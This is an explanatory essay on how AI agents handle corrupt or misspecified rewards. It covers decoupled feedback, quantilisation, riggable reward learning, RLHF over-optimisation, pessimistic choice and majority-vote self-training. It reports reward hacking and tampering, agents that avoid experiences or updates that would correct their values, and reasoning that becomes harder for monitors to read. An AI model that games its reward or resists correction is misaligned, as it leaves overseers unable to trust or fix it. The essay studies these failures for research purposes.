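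This result concerns the worst world the assumptions allow. An agent that correctly believes corruption is rare will still do well in most worlds, so preferring the state with an observed reward of 1 may be a sensible bet. But the agent hasn't certified that the observed reward is correct, because it couldn't tell if it were in the worst world.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

The robot can observe the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the reward observed in a self-observing state is too high, the robot can't detect the error from any other state. Roxanne had the same problem with her fuel gauge, because she checked it only against its own readings.

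Their remedy is decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state receives information about the reward of another. In their model, this other state is random. For example, the robot might stand in the kitchen and ask someone how much reward showering gives. The corruption then depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, not on which state the information is about.

For example, suppose there are two states, each worth either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt.

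| | Rewards seen from state 1 | Rewards seen from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2 | 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Ordinary feedback | 0 for state 1 | 1 for state 2 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |

With decoupled feedback, both states give the same pair of rewards. That pair could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which is ruled out, so the agent knows the pair is right. With ordinary feedback, either reading could be the false one.

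Two states are enough here only because they agree. If the reading for showering were 1 from the shower and 0 from the kitchen, the robot couldn't tell which to believe. Suppose it also checks from the hall and gets 0 again. For the 1 to be true, the kitchen and the hall would both have to be corrupt, which is more than the limit allows. So showering is worth 0, and the robot now knows that the shower is the corrupt state.

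The general theorem says that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can get from any state to any other, and if each state's reward meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe it from a safe state, or
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states, where q is the most that can be corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote. With 2q + 1 observations, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and agree with each other. Under these conditions, the average regret of the agent that treats readings as evidence falls to zero, although the same kind of agent failed when every state was self-observing.

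### Where the safe state comes from

One safe state can be enough, however many others are corrupt, if the agent can learn about every reward from it. Everitt and colleagues suggest a laboratory to which the robot returns from time to time, where a person carefully evaluates situations it has been in. The designers have to make the laboratory safe, and the robot has to assume that it is. The robot also has to assume a value for q, the limit on how many states can be corrupt. If every state could be corrupt, they could all provide the same false information about a reward, and the robot could not tell this from the truth.

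The assumption fits faulty sensors better than mistaken people. If the person in the laboratory wrongly thinks that cakes are worthless, the robot will get the same wrong answer in the laboratory, the kitchen and the hall, so counting the answers won't reveal the error. Likewise, the reward that favoured goblins would have favoured them wherever anyone consulted it.

Watching people is a less reliable check than asking them. A robot that infers its goals from a person's actions can still be misled by corrupt reward, although some researchers had argued that it would be immune because it has no incentive to fool itself. In a counterexample from Everitt and colleagues, the robot misperceives what a person does in one particular state and concludes that she wants to be there. It can learn about her preference only in that state, so it never corrects the mistake and stays there forever. Even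 a robot that sees everything correctly can't recover the full reward function this way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to an adjustment for each state. For example, if someone got £5 each time she entered the kitchen and paid £5 each time she left, she might behave exactly as she would if no money changed hands, so an observer couldn't detect the payments from her behaviour.

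The learning theorem also assumes that the agent visits every state often enough to collect the observations it needs, but agents that follow one policy usually don't. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) shows that when rewards are weighted sums of features, observations from the states a policy visits can leave part of the reward function undetermined. For example, an agent that enters only rooms that are both clean and quiet can learn the combined value of the two features, but not the value of each.

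### Correcting for a known error rate

An agent can also make use of an unreliable judge if it knows how unreliable the judge is. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to programs that operate a computer, where another model looks at the result and decides whether the task is done. Suppose this judge passes 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. A designer can replace each pass (1) or fail (0) with a corrected reward:

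corrected reward = (verdict − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)

A pass now counts as about 1.14 and a fail as about −0.29. A successful attempt earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1 on average, and a failed one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0. The learner gets the right reward on average even though the judge is often wrong.

But somebody has to measure the 90% and the 20% by testing the judge on attempts whose outcomes they already know. The overall pass rate isn't enough, because a 55% pass rate may mean that half the attempts succeeded, or that fewer succeeded and the judge is more lenient. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally unreliable everywhere. If nearly all its false passes come from one kind of failure, as the robot's false readings all come from the shower, a learner can find that kind of failure and repeat it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*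 (2026) proposes learning less from rewards in regions where large errors are likely. That could help with the shower if the agent could tell that large errors were likely there.

An agent with good evidence may still use it badly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) builds on the theorem of Everitt and colleagues by asking language models to diagnose a reward channel from a verified record. The models had more trouble clearing a sound channel than catching a corrupt one. By Mayo's standard, a good test has to do both. The models also showed a gap between explanation and action that other researchers had found in bandit problems, where a model can explain the right choice and then take whichever option currently yields the most reward.

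People can sometimes check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that this reasoning is less informative to a monitor when models are trained on a misspecified reward than when they are trained on a true one. So the check may be weaker when the reward is wrong, which is when people need it most.

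### Choosing at random among the good options

An agent that can't find out which states are corrupt can still limit the damage. Everitt and colleagues adapt Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation. The agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states and at most one is corrupt. The paper's formula sets the threshold at 1 − √(1/1000), or about 0.968. If high rewards are common enough that at least 32 states are above this threshold, the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state, and otherwise earns at least 0.968 per step. On average it earns at least about 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. With q corrupt states out of n, the limit on regret per step is 1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

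Randomising helps because corrupt states are often the ones a maximiser seeks out. The boat's circling scored only about 20% higher than winning the race, so an agent willing to accept a 20% lower score could have chosen from many policies that win. But if wireheading gave a far higher reading than anything else, the agent would have to accept a much lower reading to have many uncorrupted options.

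The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile gave an observed reward of 1 but was worth nothing. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty ones 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps, including a standard learner that uses a method called Q-learning and quantilisers with different thresholds. These are the average true rewards per step:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 |
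|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, Q-learning and the quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 both had an average observed reward of 0.92, but one earned about 80 times as much true reward as the other. Anyone who looked only at the observed rewards would have thought they were doing equally well.

The formula recommends a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, but with one goal tile that threshold barely outperformed Q-learning. The formula assumes that high rewards are common, whereas most tiles on this grid were worth only 0.1. The quantiliser's results also varied a lot between runs, because an agent that picks at random sometimes picks the corrupt tile. Quantilisation reduces the harm from a bad reward, but the agent still can't tell when it has picked the corrupt tile.

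### Learning a reward while acting on it

In the cases so far, the true reward was fixed, and the agent either learned it or didn't. Some agents learn their reward function from people while already trying to maximise it, which gives them a reason to influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. The child can expect a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because the reward for being a doctor is harder to earn.

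Whether the child is really learning depends on what the parents would say:

- *They always agree.* The child doesn't know whether they favour banking or medicine, but will get the same answer from either. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable, because the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent just finds out what they are.
- *Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other.* The child has an even chance of "banker" whichever parent it asks. The process is unriggable, which means that the reward function the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over all the possibilities, is the same whatever it does. But the child can still influence the outcome, because when the parents would disagree, the answer depends on whom it asks.
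- *The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor".* It can now choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

An agent with a riggable learning process will even give up reward to influence which reward function it learns. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking its mother, whichever career is right. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it expects from asking its father. But asking her is worse under both the banker and the doctor reward functions, because the child loses a point under each and gains nothing in return.

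In a simulated version, the agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither, though asking would have been easy, because the answer would have lowered the reward it expected. Without asking, it gave each career a 50% chance of being right, so it expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from going straight to the money. Judged by the answer both parents would have given, going to the money was worth −0.1.

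Making a process unriggable isn't enough to prevent this. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the rewards, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

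Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such reward-learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some default way. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time has a reason to write the note itself. If its reward is instead what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing the note. In the simulation, the default was to go to the mother, so the corrected agent treated her answer as right and no longer avoided the question.

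This stops the agent from choosing its own standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right. If the mother is wrong about the career, the corrected agent will pursue the wrong career. The designers also have to specify in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. And Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for designers who want to correct a machine's values later.

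### Should an agent avoid experiences that would retrain it?

The child in the simulation was wrong to avoid asking, but avoiding an experience can be sensible. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025), he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, in which an agent stays out of a situation on purpose because the reward there would change what it wants.

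An agent can detect that its reward signal is wrong if it chooses plans using a learned forecast of how good each plan is. Reward arrives only after the agent has acted, and then adjusts the forecast for next time. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an addictive drug. Taking it would produce a high reward, but a person who has never taken it may forecast that it would be bad for them. They decide whether to take it based on that forecast, which the drug has not yet changed.

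*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, under a stated assumption, an agent that chooses plans by the reward itself does best by tampering with its reward so that every future reward equals a fixed level. A learner that explores at random would also enter the shower before long. The robot can avoid the shower on purpose only if it understands what the shower would do to it.

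In the replies to the second post, a reader objects that a clever agent would still end up controlling its own reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button. A simple robot might be satisfied with videos of the button. A smarter one would want the real button pressed, and the reader thinks one slightly smarter than that would notice the wire behind the button and follow it to its own reward circuit. Byrnes replies that the robot could understand the wire perfectly and still want only the button pressed. Shorting the wire would seem bad to it, because doing so would make it stop caring about the button. He agrees that a robot that once tried the wire would want to do it again, as with a drug, but he doesn't think people get hooked on drugs just by learning how they work.

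People who turn down cocaine show that Byrnes's kind of agent is possible, but not how to build one. The reader suspects that people care about real outcomes because of evolution rather than what they learn in their lifetimes. If so, designers couldn't count on a robot's own learning to make it care about real outcomes.

Even an agent that can protect its values may be wrong to do so. Byrnes points out that for the programmer, incomplete exploration is good if the agent already has the desires the programmer wanted, and bad if it stops the programmer from correcting them. To the agent, it always seems good. He describes a man leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. A man leading a campaign for nuclear war would refuse the drug for the same reason. An agent would protect good and bad values alike, so protecting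 them isn't evidence that they are good.

If reward keeps changing the agent's desires, they will match the reward function more closely, and the agent will increasingly exploit that function's errors. If the updates stop early, the agent may keep whatever desires it picked up first, or apply a vague idea such as "human flourishing" badly in situations its designers never imagined. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. One reader adds that an agent can have both problems at once, so there may be no safe amount of updating.

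Decoupled feedback partly solves this problem because it lets an agent learn about an experience without having it. Someone deciding whether to smoke can look up lung cancer rates and talk to people who have tried to quit. The robot can ask in the kitchen. This works best when the agent needs facts that already matter under its present values. It works less well for the student who finds symphonies dull, since a description of what other people hear in them may still leave her bored.

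Byrnes suggests in a footnote that a software agent might also be able to build itself a way to pause after its learning algorithm has calculated a change to its desires, inspect the change, and undo it if necessary. But the agent would judge the change by the values it already had, so a robot that had learned to love the shower would undo an update that would have corrected that desire.

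## What goes wrong when a reward learned from some options is used to choose among all?

Designers could replace the robot's faulty sensor with a model of what people want. But nobody can judge every way of cleaning a house or answering a question, so people judge some options and a program estimates how they would judge the rest. The agent then searches all the options for the one with the highest estimate.

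Companies train chatbots in roughly this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual steps. Engineers train a language model to imitate example answers, then sample pairs of its answers and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

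### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R(a) is the score of answer a, then:

P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

If two answers have the same score, people should choose each half the time. An answer that scores 1 point more should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points more should win 95%. Fitting estimates the scores from people's choices. If 73 out of 100 people prefer a to b, the best estimate is that a scores 1 point more.

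In practice the reward model is a neural network that computes the scores, and training adjusts it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It can then score answers that nobody has compared, and these scores may be accurate for answers like those in the data. But as the language model learns to get higher scores, its answers become less and less like the ones people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

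### A tiny average error and a bad choice

Suppose a language model answers legal questions in three ways:

| Kind of answer | Share of the data | True value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vague | 39.9% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full of invented citations | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, so its average error on the data is only 0.001 × 0.85 = 0.00085. Yet an agent that picks the highest-scoring answer will invent citations and get a reward of 0.1 when it could have had 0.8. Testing the reward model on fresh pairs from the same source would probably miss the fault, because only about two pairs in a thousand would include an answer with invented citations.

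Engineers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original language model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for the result, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). A smaller β means stronger optimisation. In the example, this gives:

| Penalty β | Share of answers with invented citations | Average score | Average true value |
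|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.03 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Gentle optimisation helps because it mostly replaces vague answers with clear ones. Stronger optimisation raises the score further but makes the answers worse. An engineer who saw only the average scores would choose the last row.

### How small would the error have to be?

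If every option makes up at least a share p of the data, and the average error is ε, then an agent that picks the option with the highest score loses at most ε/p. In the example, that limit is 0.00085/0.001 = 0.85, and the actual loss is 0.7. To guarantee a loss below 0.05, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. If an option never appears in the data, p is zero, and even an average error of zero doesn't guarantee any limit on the loss.

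Fluri and colleagues prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a fixed source of data that includes every state and action with some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But however small the error is, there are realistic sources of data for which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems remain when engineers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

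Collecting more comparisons of the original model's answers, even an unlimited number, may not lead to the best policy either. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model usually can't represent people's preferences exactly, so fitting it finds the best approximation for the answers in the data. That approximation may be poor for other answers, just as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well and be far off further along, and more points from the same stretch won't correct it.

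One remedy is to refit the reward model during training, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current language model is more likely to write. If each answer in a pair is now three times as likely as before, the pair counts nine times as much. This method needs no new judgements, and it beat the standard method in tests on summarising text and on chatbot answers. But it can only reweight existing comparisons, so if none of them includes an invented citation, the reweighted data still won't show what people think of one.

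### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known early measurements in 2022. To avoid paying for many human judgements, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

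Researchers have since found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions earned its reward from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The model's score on a separate gold test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had declined by step 600, although the training measure had risen to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

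In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, training changed 141 of 320 answers from correct to wrong and corrected only 4, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, accuracy on a smaller test dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09.

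*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on cases where true quality, instead of rising and then falling, only improves, gets worse from the start, or gets worse before it improves. The result depends on whether the reward model overrates the answers that optimisation selects. An engineer therefore can't tell from the shape of an early curve whether more training will help.

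Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a language model trained directly on comparisons gets worse in a similar way when training moves it far from the starting model. The survey also reports that Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

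Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that the danger grows with the agent's ability. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, including rewards learned from choices. Under the conditions they set out, a highly capable agent that pursues almost any fixed reward of this kind will cause a catastrophe, though one that acts at random is safe. For example, a program that makes random changes to an energy grid's software is unlikely to get a change accepted, but a very capable program could find an extreme way to raise its score.

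The designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to avoid this by improving the reward. One choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a million choices convey at most a million bits about what the designer wants. The alternative is to limit the agent's capabilities, and Marklund and colleagues prove that the right limit gives valuable results as well as safe ones. Similarly, the true value in the table above was highest with moderate optimisation. But a designer who has only the scores, and not the true values shown in the table, can't tell where to stop.

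### Coverage and pessimism

An agent that can't collect more data can still choose more carefully. Coverage is how far the data contain the options that a policy would choose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has these estimates:

| | Estimate | Margin of error | Lowest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which people have often compared | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| C, which people have rarely compared | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

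An agent that takes the highest estimate chooses C. A pessimistic agent takes the option with the highest lowest plausible value, which is A.

If the margins are right, the pessimistic agent will never do much worse than any option that the data cover well. A is worth between 0.58 and 0.62. Because A is available, whatever the agent chooses is worth at least 0.58, so it loses at most 0.04 compared with A. But C could be worth as much as 1, in which case choosing A loses at least 0.38. The agent has certified that it did about as well as A, but it has learned nothing new about C. The two-world argument gives the same limit for untried options.

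Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. As people make more comparisons, the estimated weights approach the true ones along the directions that the comparisons test. Yet for any number of comparisons above one, there are cases in which an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, because it favours options that a few unlucky comparisons have made look too good. In the same cases, a pessimistic agent's loss roughly halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

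In their setting, the data can cover an option that nobody has compared with another. If comparisons establish how much people value each of its features, the agent can add up those values, on the same assumption as with the two painkillers. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that much earlier theory assumes fixed features like these, whereas a neural network learns its own.

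### What several reward models can catch

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes one common source of margins of error like those in the table. Engineers separately train a group of reward models, called an ensemble. If the models give an answer different scores, the engineers can subtract a penalty from its score or use the lowest score in the group.

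Suppose five models all score clear answers at about 0.8, but score answers with invented citations at 0.95, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6. The disagreement suggests that the first model's 0.95 was an accident of its training. An agent that judges each kind of answer by its lowest score will write clear answers, because their lowest score is about 0.8 and the lowest for invented citations is 0.2.

But if the people who made the comparisons were impressed by citations and didn't check them, all five models would learn to score invented citations highly, and there would be no disagreement to penalise. Something similar happens with length, since the same survey reports that users tend to prefer long answers and that reward models pick up this bias. Five models trained on those users' choices would all score longer answers higher whether or not they were better, so by Mayo's test their agreement is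 no evidence that longer answers are better. The models may also extrapolate in the same wrong direction where they have no data, especially if they share a design.

To find an error that all the models share, someone has to check the answers in another way, for example by looking up the citations.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes the reward by hand also has only some situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where possible. She writes a reward that works well on grass and dirt. She never considered lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and when the robot later meets lava, it drives straight in.

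Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants, and only about the situations for which she wrote it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward the robot would earn by following the stated reward in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the stated one.

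Suppose the robot starts out thinking that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 to Alice. The training environment had no lava, so her reward would have produced the same behaviour there in all three cases. The robot therefore has no reason to favour any of the three values, and each keeps its probability of one third. But it can learn something about grass, because her reward kept it off grass in training. That would have served Alice badly if she loved grass, so she probably doesn't.

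How the robot uses this uncertainty also matters. If it plans with lava's average value, (−10 + 0 + 10)/3 = 0, it will still drive in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst plausible reward instead, so it treats lava as −10 and goes around. This is pessimism again, with Alice's training environment as the data.

The tests used simulated worlds where lava covered 5% of the ground. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate signal for each type of terrain, and it also did well with only raw sensor readings. The task became much harder for every method when a classifier first labelled each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

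Like other pessimistic methods, this one would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. It also needs to start with a range of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. And it assumes that the designer's errors are unsystematic, so it wouldn't correct for a designer who always forgets the same thing.

Later work has tried to get more information from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets her write a separate reward for each training environment, so she doesn't have to find one that works in all of them. The robot then infers a true reward that would explain them all. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the robot ask her to compare possible rewards. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a robot can ask about the states where it is most uncertain, such as lava.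 Asking would also let it find out that she likes gold, but only if it can describe gold to her and she knows what she thinks of it.

### What was the person choosing among?

People's choices are evidence of what they want only if a robot interprets them correctly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She doesn't notice a cheaper packet that has more peanuts but dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

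Suppose the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either packet by 1 point. By the Bradley–Terry formula, her purchase raises the probability that she prefers the flashy one from 50% to 73%. After ten such trips, the robot is more than 99.99% sure. If it had known she saw only one packet, it would have stayed at 50%, because she would have bought that packet whatever her taste.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from such mistakes in small simulated worlds, where a robot watched a person cross a grid and inferred what she wanted. They compared this robot with one that knew the person's real options. The mistaken robot sometimes did better, because its mistake happened to make it more confident of the truth.

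| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's mistake | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | It adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | It does both | −0.001 |
| No | It adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | It does both | 2.06 |

In every row the typical loss was zero, because the robot usually acted the same way anyway. The average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed that she could also have taken shorter routes with less lava. Her route was the worst of those it considered, so it inferred that she liked long routes and lava.

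They suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people had more options, since this avoids the last row. But the peanut robot erred in that direction and still learned the wrong lesson. Asking people to compare two answers avoids most of the problem, because the robot knows which options they had.

Even then, the robot can infer the wrong reason for a person's choice. Van Roy describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which people compared short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and people naturally prefer clips that show progress towards the key. But the reward model accounted for each choice using only what happened within the clips, so it learned to reward being at the top of the ladder, and the program climbed up and stayed there. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose adding to each clip's score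 an estimate of what will happen next, so that the model can separate progress towards a goal from the goal itself.

### People who are still finding out what they like

A person may also not yet know which option she prefers. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person. In each round she asks for an option, and the robot gives her either that option or another. She then sees how good the option she received was, but the robot sees only what she asks for.

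Suppose an office worker has one bad meal at a new café and then asks for canteen food every day. A robot that assumes she knows her own tastes will order from the canteen, and each order will seem to add evidence that she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a robot can get stuck this way on the worse option forever.

The robot can do better by occasionally ordering from the café even though she didn't ask, so that she can judge it. If she most often asks for whichever option has been best so far, a robot that keeps trying every option, but less and less often, will bring the average loss down to zero.

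In a test with simulated people, each person had 50 rounds and four options that each paid 1 or 0. One kind of person chose the option that had done best so far nine times in ten and otherwise chose at random. A robot with a correct model of how she was learning raised her total by 2.1 points, while a robot built on the assumption that she already knew the best option lowered it by 4.0. Help based on that assumption was worse than no help for four of the five ways of learning tested.

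The people who learned best alone were not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an option after a 1 and switches at random after a 0 never settles on the best one. But the robot can tell from each of her requests what she just received, and with its help she did almost as well as the best unaided learner. Real people may learn differently from any of these, and *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who avoid risk. In all these models the person's enjoyment is the standard, so the robot can help her find what she enjoys most but can't tell whether she enjoys the right things.

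### Options that nobody has conceived

The office worker could judge the café once she had eaten there. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks what happens when people can't judge an option even after someone shows it to them. We can't give an example of an option no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests, and writes the humans' memoirs.

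In one memoir, ants have made humans feel satisfied whenever they kill an anteater. The humans build vast anteater farms, release the animals beside ant colonies, and spear them after they have eaten some of the ants. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they could never have ruled it out beforehand because they have no concept of a farm.

In another, the humans may do only things that ants can recognise, such as steering an infected ant away from the colony. They are then like the pessimistic agent, which keeps to options that the data cover. This restriction prevents the farms but also rules out an antifungal treatment, so many colonies die of a fungus that the humans could have cured.

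A third memoir describes a council that tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans do. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a fact for the council to discover, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. Rosati had a similar worry about taking advice from a fully informed version of oneself.

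The analogy assumes an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and Conitzer acknowledges that many researchers may have a more modest AI in mind. If people could understand an AI's plans with enough time and help, they could compare those plans as they now compare answers, and the comparisons could fill gaps in the data. If no person could ever understand a plan, the designers could still collect people's reactions to it, but a reward model fitted to those reactions would learn how the plan looks to someone who doesn't understand it.

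## Can a language model vouch for its own values and answers?

When people can't judge an AI's plan, its designers could ask the AI to judge it. Engineers already have language models judge their own answers to ordinary questions, because human judgements are slow and expensive. The model writes several answers, grades them, and then trains on those grades.

### When checking is easier than answering

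Self-grading can work because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but it is easy to check that 89 × 97 works. If a model writes ten answers and can tell which is best, training on that one should improve its later answers. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model picks answers and how well it writes them. Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024) call the resulting improvement "sharpening", because the model becomes more likely to give good answers that it could already give sometimes.

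A language model isn't always better at checking an answer than at producing one. If it has learned the wrong date for a battle, it will probably check its answer against the same wrong date.

The simplest way to pick an answer is to take a vote. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how often this works, if each of N answers is independently right with probability p:

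P(the majority is right) = Σ (N choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs over every k above N/2. For a yes-or-no question, it gives:

| Chance that a single answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

Voting therefore amplifies whatever the model already tends to say. It improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on the others, and nobody can tell from the votes alone which kind a given question is.

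### Training a model to agree with itself

Shafayat and colleagues' *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewards an answer if it matches the majority vote. They expected this reward to be a useful signal as long as the vote was more accurate than the model's single answers in every round of training.

Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions. It gets 70 of them right 80% of the time and the other 30 right only 30% of the time. If it answers each question many times, the vote will be right on the 70 and wrong on the 30. Now suppose training makes every answer match the vote:

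| | Single answers that are right | Votes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 70% |
| After training | 70% | 70% |

The model has improved by 5 points without being told any answers. But the gap has closed, so more training of this kind won't help. On the 30 hard questions, its accuracy has dropped from 30% to zero, yet it earns full reward on those too because it now gives the same wrong answer every time.

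*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states, as a general proposition, that rewarding a model for matching the majority makes the probability of its most likely answer approach 1 as training proceeds, whether or not that answer is true.

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can also learn to repeat a wrong answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, after 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave its final answer as 0. Another question asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derived the right formula but again answered 0. It received the full reward of 1.0 both times because all its attempts at each question gave the same answer.

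Anyone who read the working would have noticed the problem at once, but the reward couldn't be used to detect it because it compared only the final answers with one another. Roxanne's notes matched her fuel gauge for the same reason.

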